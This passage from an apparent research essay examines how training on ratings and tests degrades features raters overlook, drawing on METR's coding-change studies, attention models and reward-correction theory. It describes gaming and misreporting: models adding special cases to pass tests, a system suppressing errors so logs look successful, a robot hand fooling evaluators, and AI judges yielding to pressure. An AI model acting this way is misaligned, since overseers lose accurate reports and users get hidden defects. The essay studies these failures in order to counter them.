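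Four of the 15 had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its main function. METR estimated that fixing each one would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original developers had taken to do the tasks. Submissions that failed the tests had documentation and formatting problems about as often, so passing was little evidence of good documentation or formatting. The sample is very small, and METR advises against taking the exact numbers too seriously.

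A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, followed in March 2026. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The maintainers weren't told who had written each change, and METR mixed in human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before.

 

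The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human-written changes, although the projects had already merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with a raw rate of 34 percent would score 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the models' test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style and others because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

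These results show that tests can miss a good deal, but not that training on tests makes the features they miss worse, because neither study compared a model before and after such training. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure. The gap between test scores and acceptance seemed to widen by 9.6 points a year, but this result is weak. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the figure fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not hold for later models.

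The rejections have other possible explanations. The models had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems with quality and project standards. Maintainers also rejected human-written changes, which suggests that their tastes differ, though the adjustment allows for some of this.

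A developer could separate these explanations by asking maintainers to review code changes written by the same model before and after training on automatic tests, using only changes that pass the same tests. If the maintainers accepted fewer changes from the later version, training would have made the untested features worse. The developer could then repeat the comparison with the project's standards written into the instructions, to see whether the model had lost the ability to write acceptable code or only needed to be asked for it.

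## Could a model of attention predict where the costs will go?

Reviewers can find out which features of a model's output are poor after developers have trained it, but predicting this beforehand would be more useful. In theory, training should worsen a feature if raters give it little weight and sacrificing it improves something they do notice. Researchers could measure both before training starts.

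### A forecasting procedure

A forecast would take five steps:

1. List the features that matter to users. Experts who review some outputs without a checklist can supply much of the list.
2. Estimate each feature's attention weight by showing the feature explicitly to some raters, chosen at random, and not to others.
3. Estimate how much visible quality the model gains by giving up one unit of each feature.
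4. Rank the features by expected decline, and record the ranking before training.
5. After training, ask experts to review outputs from before and after, without telling them which is which, and compare their findings with the ranking.

The second step works like the tax labels in the supermarket. Suppose researchers make pairs of programs that are identical except that one has a security flaw. Suppose also that 55 percent of raters who see only the code prefer the secure program (log odds of 0.20), as do 73 percent of raters who also see the results of a security scan (log odds of 0.99). The attention weight is then 0.20 / 0.99, or about 0.2. The margin of error is about ±0.13 with 1,000 comparisons in each group, but about ±0.4 with 100, which makes the estimate nearly useless.

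In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment much like this with a simple computer game instead of a language model. Participants compared two routes for a delivery vehicle after learning the game's rules, such as losing a point for each move and gaining 50 for reaching the destination. One group (39 people) also saw each route's total score, another (43) saw how far each route fell short of the best possible play, and a control group (42) saw neither number. Nobody told participants to use the numbers, but each group's displayed number predicted that group's choices better than it predicted the control group's (p < 0.01).

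So displaying a feature can change its weight, as the procedure requires. But the two groups had learned the same rules, and each moved towards whichever number it saw. A display might therefore push a feature's weight above 1, and the calculation would underestimate how attentive ordinary raters are. Researchers could check for this by giving experts plenty of time to judge the same pairs without the display.

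For the third step, researchers could sample many outputs for the same request and see what the ones with the highest visible quality give up. They could also instruct the model to do whatever it takes to pass the tests, then look for what got worse. Let b be the visible quality gained for each unit of a feature given up. The condition for a trade to raise the score, g > mc, then becomes b > m, so the pressure on the feature is

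pressure = b − m

Training favours a decline when this is positive.

The table applies this to a coding assistant whose raters see the test results and skim the code. All the numbers are invented for illustration. The table uses tests passed to measure visible quality.

| Feature | Attention weight (m) | Tests gained per unit given up (b) | Pressure (b − m) | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 1 | – | – | Improves |
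| Readability | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | No decline |
| Security | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Declines slightly |
| Low maintenance cost | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Declines most |

In this example, leaving out security checks rarely helps a program pass its tests, whereas adding special cases for each test helps a lot and makes the program harder to maintain. A forecast based on attention alone would leave out this difference and rank security as most at risk, because raters give it the least weight. The forecast for security is also uncertain, since a margin of error of 0.13 on its weight is larger than the pressure of 0.05, and security might not decline at all.

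The feature that declines most isn't necessarily the one whose loss does the most harm per unit. Each unit of security given up leaves the user 0.85 worse off after counting the gain in tests passed, compared with 0.4 for maintenance. How far a feature will fall depends on how quickly the trades stop being rewarded and how hard the developer optimizes, so the pressure alone doesn't determine it.

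The final review can therefore test the direction and order of the changes, but three features are too few to test the order convincingly. A random ranking would be right one time in six with three features and one time in 720 with six.

### What the attention models add

The table treats each weight as fixed. The models of attention imply that weights change with the outputs raters see, which leads to more specific predictions.

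Raters often compare two outputs from the same model, and a flaw that both outputs share gives them no reason to prefer either one. If half of a model's programs fail to check user input, two programs picked at random will differ on this point half the time. If 95 percent fail, only 9.5 percent of pairs will differ. So a flaw can become harder to train away as it spreads, even if raters are perfectly attentive.

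The models disagree about the few pairs in which only one program checks its input. In salience theory, that program should stand out, but in Gabaix's sparsity model, raters stop looking at a feature that hardly ever varies. Suppose a missing check lowers a program's value by 4 units and the cost of attention, κ, is 1. If half of the programs lack the check, the variance is 4 and the attention weight is 0.75. If 95 percent lack it, the variance is 0.76 and the weight is zero. Researchers could test this by varying how common a flaw is in a rater's queue and measuring how often she notices the exception.

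Small, scattered costs should be easier to miss than one large cost. Suppose a change adds 8 units of maintenance cost, either in one badly designed function or as one unit in each of eight files. If importance is the square of the cost and κ is 2, the sparsity model gives the single fault a weight of 0.97 and each small one a weight of zero. Focusing predicts the same pattern, while relative thinking predicts the opposite. Focusing did better in experiments when choices were complicated or hurried, as reviewing eight files often is. If this carries over to raters, training would tend to replace a few serious faults with many minor ones.

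Large costs attract attention, which should limit how large a hidden cost becomes. If importance is again the square of the cost c, a rater overlooks an amount κ/c of any cost large enough to notice. When κ is 4, she overlooks all of a cost of 2, but only 1 unit of a cost of 4 and half a unit of a cost of 8. Training would then increase a hidden cost only until raters begin to check for it.

This limit is probably weaker in practice. Shoppers in the tax experiment overlooked twice as much money when the tax tripled, whereas the formula implies they should have overlooked less. The limit also depends on people being able to see how large a cost is. A sprawling function looks worse to a rater as it gets longer, but the rater may not see whether one missing line can cause a trivial bug or expose every customer's password.

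A brief search found no study that tests any of these three predictions on people who rate AI outputs. The nearest evidence comes from *Bias in the Loop* (2025), in which people corrected the annotations that an AI system had made in emission tables. The accuracy of the annotations in the first three tables had no effect on how people handled the next seven. If attention quickly followed expectations, people who had just seen several errors should have checked more carefully. But three tables may be too few to change people's expectations.

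### Why a forecast might fail

The same choices fit many combinations of value and attention, so ordinary preference data can't determine the attention weights, and the procedure needs an experiment. Asking raters what they care about would be cheaper, but their answers are a poor guide to what they reward.

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared people's stated priorities with their ratings of AI answers. They used PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people said how important seven qualities of an AI system's answers were to them, then rated answers from 21 models. Participants gave factual accuracy an average importance of 89 out of 100. But their ratings were at least as strongly associated with features the survey hadn't asked about, such as length, formatting and the language of refusals, as with text-based measures of the seven qualities.

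People who gave a quality high priority favoured models that other participants considered strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on the text-based measure of it. They may still have known what they valued, because a program may be bad at measuring something like creativity. Specific requests were more informative than general priorities. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation.

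Raters' explanations of their choices can also mislead. In the choice-blindness test from *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 people had to justify their choices but still missed 91 percent of 200 swaps between chosen and rejected answers. One participant picked an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then, after the swap, praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate" despite its factual errors.

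Even an accurate weight may become outdated, because training changes what raters see. The programs that misled student raters had more tangled logic after training, so a weight measured on the earlier programs would have been too high. What people learn to attend to may also not carry over to a new task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to judge routes by total score or by shortfall from the best play, then gave them a different game. Those who had learned about total scores shifted towards using them in the new game, while those who had learned about shortfalls did not, perhaps because the method was tiring. A developer would need to remeasure the weights after each round of training and shouldn't expect a forecast to hold much longer.

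Weights are also hard to measure for individuals. Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much people cared about length, but the typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate that person's weights well. Using personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of everyone's choices. Forecasts for a whole group of raters are more realistic than forecasts for each rater.

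Finally, nobody can forecast the decline of a feature that isn't on the list. Researchers could estimate how much the list leaves out by asking the final reviewers for an overall verdict as well as a score for each feature. If the verdicts got worse and the scores didn't explain why, the list would be missing something important, but researchers would learn this too late to use it in the forecast.

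### Correcting for what a rater believes

A developer who knew the attention weights could also use them to correct the reward. If raters' choices imply that a unit of accuracy is worth 0.2, and their attention weight on accuracy is 0.2, dividing the first number by the second gives the true value, 1. If the developer wrongly puts the weight at 0.1, the corrected value is 2, and training will reward accuracy too much. If the weight is zero, the choices carry no information about the value of accuracy, so this method can't recover it. Someone still has to measure how accurate the answers are before applying the corrected reward.

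Lang and colleagues analysed a more general correction, for raters who see only part of a system's work. Such a rater judges a log by averaging over what she thinks might have happened. If B is the table of her beliefs and G lists the true values, her judgements are B × G. The developer knows B and wants to recover G.

Their theorem is that even with unlimited comparisons, the developer can recover only

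G + G′ + a constant

where G′ is any set of changes that cancel out in all of the rater's averages, so that B × G′ = 0. (The changes must also be ones that rewards for individual states of the system could produce.) The constant is harmless, because it raises every value equally. Lang and colleagues call the possible changes G′ the ambiguity.

This ambiguity can be serious. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the system suppresses errors, and both kinds of success are worth 11. If the rater thinks the two are equally likely, we can infer from her choices only that their values average 11. Values of 21 with suppression and 1 without it would fit her choices just as well as 11 for both.

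Suppose the developer settles on those values and already knows the others, and that the installation works half the time. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 8 and logging them −1.5, although the true values are 3 and 3.5. Further comparisons of the same logs wouldn't expose the mistake. In another example from the paper, some values that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse behaviour than making no correction.

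When there is no ambiguity, the developer can recover all the values up to the constant. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs then cause only small errors in the values. The guarantee gets weaker as the beliefs come closer to leaving an ambiguity, just as dividing by an attention weight becomes riskier as the weight nears zero.

A rater is unlikely to assign a probability to every possible history of a computer system, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that she forms beliefs about features instead. In an earlier experiment they use as an example, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of it. A developer who knew what the evaluators believed could credit their approval to grasping rather than to the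 hand's actual position.

The attention weight, m, gives a simple version of such a belief. A rater who partly checks a feature believes its amount is m times the true amount plus (1 − m) times her default. Lang and Forré show that the developer can recover all the values if the rater's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

They admit that nobody has an explicit list of the features people use. They propose a broader belief model that can represent any values and judgements the true model allows, perhaps built from the internal representations of a large AI model. This reduces the need for an exact list, but the idea is still theoretical.

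### What remedies do to attention weights

Developers can also try to raise the weights themselves. Xing's analysis implies that changing how people rate outputs helps only if it increases attention to the comparisons that matter. The main options increase attention to different kinds of cost.

| Remedy | Where it can raise the weight | Where the weight stays low |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying hidden costs | Features on the display | Features not on the display |
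| Delayed feedback | Costs that appear before the rating | Costs that appear later or never |
| Random deep review | Anything an expert can find | Comparisons that no expert reviews |
| AI-assisted rating | Errors that the AI system flags | Errors that it misses |

The game experiment is the most direct recent evidence that a display can change raters' choices. Rewards learned from the choices of people who saw the displayed numbers also produced near-optimal play more often than rewards learned from the control group. The one exception was that, for one of the two numbers, both did equally well with the largest amount of data. The researchers could calculate the numbers exactly because they had written the rules of the game, but a developer has no formula for the maintenance cost of a program.

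Directing raters' attention with a checklist takes less effort, but they may then neglect what isn't on it. In the legal study by Yang and colleagues, rankings from direct comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.150 for rankings from checklist scores. The lawyers' preference for longer answers may explain much of the difference. Still, experts recognise some qualities they can't list in advance. It may be safer to show raters evidence of a specific cost, such as the result of a security scan, and still ask which output is better overall.

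When raters give feedback after a cost has appeared, the weight they put on it can rise from zero to nearly full. In 2025 experiments, simulated shoppers gave more useful ratings of a chatbot's advice when they first learned what they had bought. For the coding assistant, a rating after six months could include the trouble of maintaining the program, but a security flaw might still be undiscovered. Comparisons also record only which output was better, not by how much. If a flaw causes a disaster in one case out of a hundred, the program may lose only one comparison in a hundred because of it, however large the disaster.

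Deep review means that experts check some comparisons thoroughly. If they give every feature its full weight and review a random share q of the comparisons, the average weight rises from m to

m + q(1 − m)

This is roughly the weight that the reward model learns when the outputs differ only slightly. In the invented table, experts would have to review about 6 percent of comparisons to remove the pressure on security, but half of them to remove the pressure on maintenance. If the developer counted each expert verdict ten times, experts would need to review only 9 percent to remove the pressure on maintenance, but their mistakes would also count ten times.

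The maintainers in METR's 2026 study found faults that tests had missed, but METR did not train a model on their verdicts, so the study doesn't show how much such reviews would improve training. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing costly reviews of everything a system did with cheap reviews of part of it, and cite 2024 work by Mallen and Belrose on how to balance the two.

Close comparisons are more worth reviewing than clear-cut ones. *Aligning to Illusions* reports an experiment that deliberately reversed 30 percent of the labels used to train a reward model. Reversing the labels on clear-cut pairs left the reward signal mostly intact, while reversing them on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. Xing likewise recommends being suspicious when raters split almost evenly on a comparison that matters for safety. But raters can agree on the wrong answer, so experts should also review some pairs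 at random.

In the same label-reversal experiments, randomly reversing 10 percent of labels reduced the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. When half the labels were reversed, choosing the highest-scoring of many responses was no better than choosing at random, yet the reward model's scores for the chosen responses kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

AI-assisted rating can raise the average weight while lowering it for the errors the AI misses. Suppose an AI checker flags 60 percent of security flaws. Raters used to catch 10 percent of flaws, but now trust the checker and catch only 2 percent of those it misses. The average weight rises from 0.1 to about 0.61, but the weight on unflagged flaws falls to 0.02. Training would then favour the kinds of flaw that the checker doesn't recognise.

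*Bias in the Loop* gives some reason to expect this kind of trust. People who viewed AI more favourably left more of the system's errors uncorrected, although the task had objectively right answers. More than half of the annotators hadn't answered the attitude survey, and they were about as accurate as those who liked AI more. The comparison between attitudes is observational, so it doesn't establish that liking AI caused people to miss more errors.

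Replacing human raters with AI judges introduces other weaknesses. *Aligning to Illusions* tested 15 language models as judges by telling them that they had preferred the response they had in fact rejected. Nine of them almost never accepted this. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 1.5 percent of the false statements when its first answer included reasons, but 51.7 percent when it contained only its choice. When the experimenter described the judges' choices correctly but pressed them to change their minds, the typical judge switched 91 percent of the time. Before relying on an AI judge, a developer would have to measure its attention weights too, by testing whether its choices change when a hidden cost is displayed.
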